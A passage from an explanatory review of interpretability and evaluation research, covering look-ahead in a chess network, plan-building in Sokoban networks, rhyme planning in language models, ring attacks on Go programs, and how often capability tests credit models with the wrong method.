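The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test whether information on h4 affects the choice of g6. They made a small change to the board that strongly affected the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activity from the changed position into the original one, one square at a time. In layer 10, copying the activity for the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by an average of 1.88, enough to cut a probability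 of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Copying the activity for the most influential square with no special role in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to cut 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

An attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Deleting that one connection, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece, such as the rook. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from passing on information from that move's destination square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. A probe predicted the third move 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random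 weights.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but only in puzzles chosen to require it. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed a single line of play, so they did not test for search.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) followed the same network's look-ahead further. A probe could detect some information about the seventh move, the player's fourth, but with low accuracy. The network also relied on different attention heads depending on which squares the moves shared and whether they led to checkmate. In 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other. This suggests that the network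 compares alternatives, as a search does.

Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The network might have learned many short combinations, in which case the activity on h4 would be part of recognizing one of them. Cruz suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules, where familiar combinations would be less useful.

### Right answers that the chess network discards

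Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles the network got wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined some of those in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by reading off the move each layer would choose if the later layers contributed nothing. They found 8,648 hard puzzles in which an earlier layer chose the right move but the final output did not. The network solved 23,601 puzzles selected by the same rules.

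Look-ahead was also working in the failed puzzles. The third move's square still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could predict the third move up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. But 87 per cent of the failed puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network played a quiet move instead of the solution. Sandmann and colleagues proposed that the network's last layers favour safe moves, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

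To test this, they steered the activity in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had failed. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The steered network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so some of the benefit may come from bolder play in general, which tends to work well in puzzles.

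An observer who saw only the wrong moves might conclude that the network can't look ahead in these positions, which would be under-attribution. Similarly, after two weeks of training, Packard and McGaugh's rats still remembered the place, but a habit controlled which way they turned.

### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards alone and was given no model of how moves change the board. The network has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and carries its activity over to the next move.

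Bush and colleagues required evidence that the network forms plans, evaluates their consequences and acts on them. They trained probes to predict from the network's activations, for each square, the direction in which a box would next leave it, if any did. Together, the probes' outputs traced routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and the network replaced routes that turned out to be blocked.

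The researchers then built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They altered the network's activity to remove the short route from its plan and mark the start of the long one. When they made these changes in the last layer, the network solved the level by the long route in 98.8 per cent of trials for the player and 80.6 per cent for a box. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of trials, respectively.

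Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on standard difficult levels. Their probe predicted over 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps in advance. When they held the network at the starting position for six extra steps, its success rate rose by 4.7 per cent, and the plan they read from its activity became longer and more accurate. In the levels it solved only with the extra steps, the network had previously pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

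The network also gains computing time by sometimes walking in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every move reduces its reward. The six extra steps of computation eliminated about three quarters of these circles. A network that only recognized the right move would not benefit from the delay.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds its plans. The network has 96 grids of activity that map onto the board, and 59 of them represent paths. In a grid for "box right", for example, high activity on a square means that a box there will go right. The network first marks squares beside the boxes and targets. Small patterns of weights then extend the paths a little at a time from both ends, with a bias toward straight lines. Obstacles produce negative activity, which travels back along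 a path and erases it, leaving room for another route. When two directions are active on the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

To test this description, the researchers erased what the path grids had stored from earlier steps. Doing this to 37 path grids lowered the success rate by 41.3 per cent, while doing it to the 37 grids that don't hold paths lowered it by 10.5 per cent.

Whether this counts as search depends on how strictly one defines search. In 2024 the team reported, with low confidence, that it had found no sign of the network generating several plans, evaluating them and picking the best. The mechanism described in 2025 comes closer, since it develops competing routes and eliminates bad ones. But it does not seem to score routes by length, as a programmer's search might. It usually selects the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target first.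 Each step is also a simple local rule, so this is another case of narrow rules that, properly connected, carry out a more general procedure.

The procedure fails on long paths. The network trained on 10 by 10 grids, and the 2024 team adapted its output for larger boards. It then solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15, but none that were 16 by 16 or larger, however much time it had to compute. In the later study, strengthening the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 allowed it to solve a 40 by 40 level. The failure therefore seems to come partly from a weak signal, as in the taxi model that had a good map but lost track of its position.

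### Planning a rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to consider possible rhymes before it starts a line of verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it a line ending in "grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "starving rabbit". Signals for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the last word and then choose one that rhymed.

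The signal for "rabbit" also helped produce the words leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed that signal, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also inserted a signal for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about rain, for example, inserting "green" produced a line about the world being wet and green.

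Lindsey and colleagues found signals for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised or their tools may have missed the plan. They estimate that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They defined planning as having a representation of a future word that causes the model to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. In one test, the model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" instead of "a", it has to anticipate "accountant".

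The model with 14 billion weights chose "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Removing the signals for the planned word made "an" less likely but hardly changed the likelihood of "a", probably because "a" is the default. In a similar test, models with fewer than 14 billion weights could work out that one dog was left, but they did not use that answer early enough to choose the right verb and wrote "there are 1 dog".

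Rhyming gave a different result. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 per cent of couplets with a perfect rhyme. Near the end of the second line, it retrieved the sound to match from the end of the first. When the researchers changed the stored rhyme, the larger models switched to the new one about 40 per cent of the time, but the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. The models had stored a rhyme but, apart from a few short phrases such as "in the night", had not planned the line around it.

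Ma and Rui (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Where's the Plan?* with three families of models. At the line break, a probe could detect the coming rhyme in all three, and more easily in larger models. But replacing the activity there showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. Size can't be the whole explanation, because in *What's the plan?* (2026), researchers could change the rhyme by intervening at the line break in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, which is almost as large.

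### Encircled stones in Go

The strongest Go programs search, because programmers built the search in. A neural network suggests moves and judges the positions that the search reaches. In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that a weak program could beat KataGo, which plays far above human strength, by leading it to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo failed to detect the danger in time. The attack could succeed even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, and one of the researchers learned to win this way without a computer's help.

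In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. For one of them, KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training, and the resulting version never lost to the original attacker. But after further training against this version, the attacker won 92 per cent of games, again with rings. This further training took 8 per cent of the computing power used for the defence.

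The team then put a defender and an attacker through nine rounds in which each trained against the other. The final defender beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a newly trained attacker won 81 per cent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. This new attacker had used less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power. The researchers also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which lost to ring attacks too.

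Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent ring shapes, a feature that amateur players easily learn. The failed defences support this conclusion. When the attackers varied the size of the ring and the stones inside it, which hardly matter to a person, the defenders had to learn each variation almost separately. A program with a general concept of an encircled ring should have coped with all of them.

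But researchers can't tell from lost games alone which part of a program is at fault. KataGo handles captures well in almost every other position, so it may have a sound general method with one component that fails on rings. For example, a network that judged a group's safety by passing information from stone to neighbouring stone could go wrong when the information travelled round a loop. The search might not correct the error, because it relies on the network's judgments. A program can also compute the right answer internally and still play the wrong move, as the chess network did. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to test whether the network represents the danger to a ring, and whether strengthening that representation changes its play.

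### How far and how generally networks plan

There is good evidence that some networks plan without being programmed to. It is hard to compare how far ahead they plan in different games, because fifty steps in Sokoban may be mostly walking along a path on a board that only the player changes, while in chess an opponent chooses every second move. In both games, researchers have shown that plans affect what the network does, but not that it plans in every position.

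The Sokoban results extend beyond a single network. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanism in four other networks trained separately, and Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. But each network had learned to plan in the game it was trained on, and nobody has shown that a plan-building mechanism learned in one game works in another.

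Language models seem to learn to plan one task at a time. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that they start with tasks where planning most reduces their training errors. Models have to choose between "a" and "an" far more often than they have to complete a couplet. Hanna and Ameisen add that ordinary training may give models little reason to plan, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant". A model that trains on its own output, as in reinforcement learning, has to continue from its mistake.

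Hanna and Ameisen looked inside models with up to 14 billion weights, and Lindsey and colleagues studied a commercial model from 2024. Planning generally increased with size in the Qwen-3 family, so larger and more recent models may plan further ahead than the models in these studies.

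## How often do capability tests credit a model with the wrong method?

Researchers had to look inside networks to find their plans and maps, whereas most judgments about what AI models can do come from capability evaluations. Nobody knows how often the scores lead people to credit a model with the wrong method. But several studies have measured this error on particular tests by asking a model for the rule behind each answer, withholding information that a question supposedly requires, or checking written solutions step by step.

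An early example involves BERT, a Google language model that did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested it on pairs that share words but differ in meaning, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". BERT usually judged that the second sentence followed from the first, so it apparently relied on overlapping words.

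### The rules behind right answers

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to solve puzzles and state the rule behind each answer. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set of 480 about 16 simple ideas, such as above and below or inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The study first appeared in October 2025, and the figures below are from its 2026 revision.

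The models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They received the grids as images or as text, with the digits 0 to 9 standing for colours. They could also run Python code. An answer counted as right only if every cell matched and the model used the requested format.

The researchers sorted the rules by hand. They classed a rule as intended if it captured the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, unintended if it fitted all the examples in some other way, and wrong if it did not fit them. In one puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to sort the least frequent colours by their code numbers and return the second. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer, although the code numbers are arbitrary.

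The next table shows how often right answers came with each kind of rule. The human figures come from an earlier study in which people solved the same puzzles as images.

| | Puzzles answered correctly | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
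| Gemini, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Claude, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 3.0% |
| Gemini, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| People, images | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

On text, o3 scored slightly higher than people, but 27 per cent of its right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. Beger and colleagues put the human figure at about 7 per cent, counting answers with unclear or missing rules in the total. Without those answers it is 9 per cent, still only a third of o3's.

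People saw pictures while o3 read digits, so the comparison isn't quite even. People given digits might also find patterns in them, but nobody has tested this. When o3 was given images, its share of unintended and wrong rules was about the same, at 30 per cent, but it solved far fewer puzzles. The image figures for Claude and Gemini are based on only 33 and 28 right answers.

It is also debatable whether an unintended rule is a wrong method, and Beger and colleagues do not call such rules incorrect. One puzzle asks about the shape at the bottom of a pile, and Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. Covered shapes lose cells, so this rule works on the examples and the puzzle's other test grids, but it would fail if the bottom shape were mostly uncovered. If only rules that fail the examples count as wrong methods, o3's rate on text falls from 27 to 6 per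 cent.

### Right rule, wrong answer

The study also measured the opposite error, in which a model states the intended rule but gets the grid wrong. The next table gives the study's percentages as numbers of puzzles out of 480.

| | Right answer with an unintended or wrong rule | Wrong answer with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 99 | 11 |
| Claude, text | 49 | 64 |
| Gemini, text | 80 | 11 |
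| o3, images | 42 | 94 |
| Claude, images | 13 | 50 |
| Gemini, images | 6 | 91 |

The usual score overrates o3 and Gemini on text and underrates all three models on images. It also exaggerates the differences between models. On text, o3 solved 363 puzzles and Claude 264, but o3 stated the intended rule for 275 puzzles and Claude for 276.

When the puzzles were presented as images, many of the failures came from poor vision. The models misjudged the size of a grid, put shapes slightly out of place or confused colours. The researchers found such errors in 49 to 77 per cent of the puzzles they could assess. Gemini solved only 28 puzzles from images but stated the intended rule for 113.

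Some of Claude's failures were only formatting errors. When it worked from text without Python, it often put brackets around the rows of its grid or separated them with commas. Accepting these formats raised its score from 60.2 to 72.5 per cent.

### Does a model use the rule it states?

All these rates depend on the rules the models stated, and a model's account of its own method can be false. Claude 3.5 Haiku described column addition, but researchers had traced a quite different method. Beger and colleagues therefore checked whether each rule matched the grid the model gave with it, and it did in 92 to 98 per cent of cases.

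This check catches rules that have nothing to do with the answer. But Haiku's explanation would have passed it, because column addition also gives 95 for 36 + 59. Similarly, a model could find a grid by one method and then write a different rule that fits it.

A match between a model's rule and its answer is more informative when the answer is wrong in an unusual way. In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number and remove the first two. This rule fitted the examples but produced the wrong grid on the test. A model that was looking for the top and bottom objects would be unlikely to make that mistake.

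The team also ran a small experiment that didn't depend on explanations. They took puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the better-known test on which ConceptARC is based, and replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". The puzzles were otherwise the same, but the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 77 and 81 per cent on two runs to 63 and 67 per cent. This suggests the model relies partly on the digits, as many of the unintended rules do, although the symbols may also be harder for it to process.

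A model doesn't always give the same kind of rule for the same puzzle. When the researchers gave each model 48 of the puzzles three times, its overall rates were stable, but its rules fell into the same class all three times for only 54 to 56 per cent of the puzzles. Some of this variation may come from the people who classified the rules, since any two of them agreed on average 85 per cent of the time on a sample of 192 rules.

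### Questions answered without the picture

A model that can answer a question about an image without seeing it must have another way to reach the answer. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested this on 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Random guessing would score 20 per cent. GPT-5 scored 66.3 per cent with the images and 37.7 per cent without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored about the same as GPT-5 when the images were removed.

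GPT-5's advantage over guessing depended on the answer options. When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without pictures fell to 20 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. GPT-4o had the lowest score without pictures, 3.4 per cent, because it usually refused to answer, which is a sensible response to a missing picture.

Gu and colleagues also took 40 questions and swapped each picture for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent, which they interpret as a sign that models rely on learned links between pictures and answers. But a model that ignored the pictures would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero. GPT-5 chose the new correct answer about half the time, so it was using many of the pictures. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new pictures may have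 been harder to read.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with four models and six sets of questions about images or videos. They withheld the images without telling the models. They report that the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy on average, and often described details of pictures they had never received. The next table shows three of the models' scores on two sets of medical and biological questions, calculated from the paper's counts.

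| | MicroVQA, no images | MicroVQA, with images | MedXpertQA-MM, no images | MedXpertQA-MM, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 43.9% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 49.2% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 37.9% | 77.8% |

On these two sets, Gemini 3 Pro kept a little under half of its accuracy, so the models differed widely around the average. Some of the accuracy the models kept was also luck. Both sets have five options per question, so random guessing would score 20 per cent. Another of the six sets has yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

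Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same collection, it outscored the leading models that could see the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It had an advantage over the radiologists because it had trained on over half a million questions from that collection. The result shows that many of the questions contain enough clues to be answered without the X-rays, but it doesn't show that the other models used those clues.

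A common way to find questions that a model can answer without the image is to tell it the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse when told to guess than when it received the question as though the image were there, so this method probably misses some of these questions. *Mirage Probes* (2026) suggests that models answering without an image may either rely on patterns in the text or build a false internal representation of the picture and answer from that.

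The score without images shows how many right answers could have come from something other than the picture. A model that can answer from the text may still use the picture when it has one, so none of these scores measures how often models use the wrong method. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

Removing the suspect questions is also hard. Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image, which removed 77 per cent of MicroVQA. But if three models guessed at random among five options, at least one of them would be right on 49 per cent of the questions, so chance alone could explain much of the deletion. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent with the images, which is worse than guessing. The filter may therefore have kept questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, as well as questions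 that require the image.

### Right answers with faulty working

Checkers can also look for errors in written solutions that end with the right answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) covers solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Of the 154 solutions with a right final answer, 24 (16 per cent) contained a reasoning error.

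Other studies report quite different rates. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) attributes 8.2 to 44.1 per cent of leading models' right answers on science problems to invalid shortcuts. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) finds flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69 per cent of the right answers of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of five older models' solutions to problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Among solutions with the right final answer, only 12.5 per cent of o1's and 14.3 per cent of o3-mini's were correct in full, and none of the other three models' were.

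| Source | Models | What counts as a wrong method | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beger and colleagues, text puzzles | o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Stated rule is unintended or wrong | 19–28% |
| Beger and colleagues, text puzzles | The same | Stated rule doesn't fit the examples | 6–9% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Written solution contains an error | 16% |
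| *Right Answer, Wrong Method* | Leading models of 2026 | Solution relies on an invalid shortcut | 8–44% |
| *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B | Reasoning scores below 0.8 on the paper's scale | 50–69% |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | o1, o3-mini and three others | Full solution contains an error | 86–100% |

A written solution can contain an error even when the method is sound, because the solver may make a slip that later cancels out or makes no difference. The olympiad figures also come from models of 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

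### Right once and right every time

A model with a general method should answer easy variations of a question as reliably as the original. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three versions with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

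The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the related versions, their average fell to 86 per cent, with individual models ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues contrast such failures with the models' success at the hardest problems, including a formally verified result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

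The lower figure doesn't show that the models used a different method for each version, because rare, random errors add up across versions. A model that answers each question correctly 97 per cent of the time will get four in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. A model that reliably solved one version and reliably failed another would be evidence of a narrow method.

A single failure also doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. Given four tries, the five best models succeeded on every group of questions. Someone who sees one of them miscount the mugs and concludes that it can't count would make an error of under-attribution.

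### Abilities that tests hide

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that a fair comparison should place similar limits on people and machines. For example, an altered image may fool a network but not a person because the alteration is too faint for people to see. The network's mistake then shows that the two differ in what they can detect, but not necessarily in how they recognize objects.

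Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of anthropocentric bias, the habit of judging models by human standards that may not suit them. One is overlooking obstacles that stop a model from showing an ability it has, such as the missing instructions in the nested-sentence test that Lampinen repeated. A test may also demand an awkward format or leave the model too little room to compute. Another process inside the model may also override the right answer, as in the chess network that discarded winning moves.

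The other form of bias is to dismiss a method that works because people don't use it. This is a risk when interpreting the ConceptARC results. An unintended rule suggests that a model doesn't share human concepts, but some unintended rules may be perfectly general. Testing a rule on new puzzles helps show whether it is general.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models*, compared demanding ways of asking a question with simpler ones, such as checking which of two continuations a model gives a higher probability. The demanding versions lowered scores more for smaller models. So when an ability seems to appear as models get larger, part of the difference may be that larger models handle the test format better.

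The best-known recent dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models that reason in writing on several puzzles that can be made steadily harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of discs grew. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt made little difference. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason through such problems.

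Alex Lawsen replied that the test had confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. A tower of n discs requires 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so models had to write out 1,023 moves for ten discs. Some explicitly stopped because the list was getting too long. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that would print the moves, models wrote correct programs. He also pointed out that some of the Apple team's river-crossing puzzles, in which a small boat has to ferry a group across under certain rules, had no solution, yet the scoring counted failures to solve them as errors.

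Small slips could also explain part of the collapse. A model that knows the algorithm and gets 99 per cent of its moves right would finish seven discs without error 28 per cent of the time, eight discs 8 per cent of the time and ten discs almost never. A model could therefore know the right procedure and still score zero on ten discs.

These replies don't explain all the results. The models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of space left. One model also failed a river crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, while it could solve a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31. A correct program for the Tower of Hanoi also doesn't prove that a model can work out the solution, because such programs are common in textbooks. The Apple results are good evidence that these models could not reliably write out long procedures,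 but weak evidence that they did not know them.

Sometimes a test's answer key is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A model that solved one of these correctly would be marked wrong.

### Why there is no base rate

The base rate is the probability that a new claim about a model's method is wrong, estimated before anyone has studied that model. Averaging the published rates would give a nearly meaningless estimate of it.

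Researchers usually choose a test because they suspect a shortcut. Kelly and colleagues, for instance, kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. Results also vary by subject. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), images raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point in one domain and 77 points in another, so an average over the ten domains would depend mainly on which ones the researchers included.

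Results also go out of date, sometimes within weeks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies how models apply rules that have exceptions. An earlier version reported a failure on one group of 11 cases, but all 11 answers were correct in a rerun with full records. Several other results also failed to replicate six weeks later under the same prompt and test program.

The definitions differ even more. Depending on the study, a wrong method may be an unintended rule, an invalid shortcut or any error in a long solution. These rates also describe individual answers, while people usually make claims about models. If o3 states the intended rule for 73 per cent of its right answers, the claim that it "solves these puzzles by abstract reasoning" is only partly true.

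To get a usable base rate, researchers would have to start from claims instead of tests that already look suspicious. They could list every reported inability and every ability that developers reported for their models in a given year, then draw a random sample. For each claim, they would need to decide in advance which method it implies the model uses or lacks, how precisely to describe that method, and how often the model must use it for the claim to count as true. They would then have to check the method on the exact version of the model that the claim was about, using evidence beyond the model's answers and stated rules.

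About 300 claims would be enough to estimate a rate near 27 per cent to within 5 percentage points, but mistakes in checking could still distort the estimate. If the checkers misjudged one in ten sound claims and one in ten unsound ones, a true error rate of 5 per cent would appear as 14 per cent. To measure their own errors, they would need cases where the method is already known. Such cases are scarce, since researchers still disagree about how even small networks add.

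## Which behavioural tests tell two procedures apart?

Two very different methods can be right equally often. To tell them apart, a tester has to describe each one precisely enough to predict what it would do in situations the system has not yet faced, then test the system where the predictions differ. For example, Elvis the corgi's two possible rules gave the same route from the beach, so only starting him in the water could tell them apart.

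### How much one result is worth

Suppose a tester thinks that two accounts of a system, A and B, are equally likely. On ordinary questions, A predicts a success rate of 95 per cent and B predicts 90 per cent. After one success, the probability of A is

0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) = 51 per cent

so the tester has learned almost nothing. If the tester can find questions on which A predicts 90 per cent and B only 30, one success raises the probability of A to 75 per cent.

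| Success rate if A is true | Success rate if B is true | Probability of A after one success | Probability of A after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |

More ordinary questions help, but slowly. It takes 21 correct answers in a row on ordinary questions to raise the probability of A above the 75 per cent that one well-chosen question can give. If the system gets 95 of 100 ordinary questions right, exactly as A predicts, the odds in favour of A are still only about 5 to 1. If it gets nine of ten well-chosen questions right, the odds are about 2,800 to 1.

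These figures hold only if the answers are independent, and they compare only A with B. Each success is equally strong evidence for A and for any third procedure that also succeeds on 90 per cent of the well-chosen questions.

### Four ways to make the predictions differ

Researchers can change the situation after the system has started or finished learning. A system that keeps using new information will adjust, while one that fixed its response earlier will carry on, which is why researchers made balls swerve in mid-flight. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a standard test of this kind for animals, called outcome devaluation. An animal learns to press one lever for one flavour of food pellet and a second lever for another. Experimenters then pair one flavour with illness, away from the levers, and let the animal press again without giving it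 any food. An animal that presses because it expects a particular pellet will avoid the lever for the spoiled flavour, while one that presses out of habit will treat both levers as before, because pressing has not yet led to anything bad. Animals often avoid that lever when tested early in training but keep pressing it after long practice.

A tester can also change a quantity that only one of the procedures uses, as researchers did when they altered gravity for virtual fielders. If behaviour changes in the predicted direction, a procedure that ignores the quantity can't be the full explanation. In small networks that add two numbers, the gap between the numbers is such a quantity, because it affects the pizza algorithm's scores but not the clock's. A null result is weaker evidence, since the change may have been too small to affect behaviour.

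Errors are often more informative than right answers, because procedures that give the same right answer can make different errors. Suppose one program drops the carry from the units column and another misreads every 7 as a 1. Asked for 57 + 68, the first returns 115 and the second 119, so a single mistake can separate programs with similar scores. But an error may come from the information a system receives rather than from its procedure. For instance, the desert ant's homing errors fitted a crude averaging rule, but a distorted compass reading could also mislead an ant that adds correctly.

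Finally, a tester can make the problem larger and measure time or accuracy. A program that adds by counting up in ones needs 5,000 steps for 9,000 + 5,000, while column addition works through four columns. A lookup table takes about the same time for every sum it contains and fails on the rest. Accuracy should fall abruptly where a set of narrow rules stops applying, and gradually if a general method makes occasional slips. An abrupt fall still needs checking because it can have other causes. The Sokoban network failed abruptly on larger boards, partly because its path signals were too weak.

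### The two-step task

Psychologists designed the two-step task to tell planning from habit by a person's choices alone. They call planning "model-based", because it uses an internal model of what each action leads to, and habit "model-free". *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the task with 17 people, who each did about 200 trials.

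On each trial, the person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to screen 1 on 70 per cent of trials and to screen 2 on the rest, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers another choice between two options, either of which may pay money. Each option's chance of paying drifts slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

Suppose someone chooses A, lands unexpectedly on screen 2 and wins. Someone acting from habit tends to choose A again, because a win strengthens whatever came before it. A planner would switch to B, because screen 2 now looks better and B usually leads there.

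| What happened after choosing A | Habit favours | Planning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | A | A |
| Usual screen, no win | B | B |
| Unusual screen, win | A | B |
| Unusual screen, no win | B | A |

Daw's participants showed both patterns. In the model that best fitted their choices, the median weights were 61 per cent for habit and 39 per cent for planning.

Measuring how much people win can't replace this analysis. When Akam and colleagues simulated the original task, a planner won on 55.7 per cent of trials and a simple habit learner on 55.8 per cent. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in simulations that planning does not improve accuracy on this task.

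### Habits that look like planning

Researchers have tried to make planning worthwhile, especially for animals, by making the task more predictable. Akam and colleagues simulated a version where the usual link held 80 per cent of the time and each screen had a single option. One screen gave a reward on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. The planner was now rewarded on 64.9 per cent of trials and the habit learner on 59.4 per cent.

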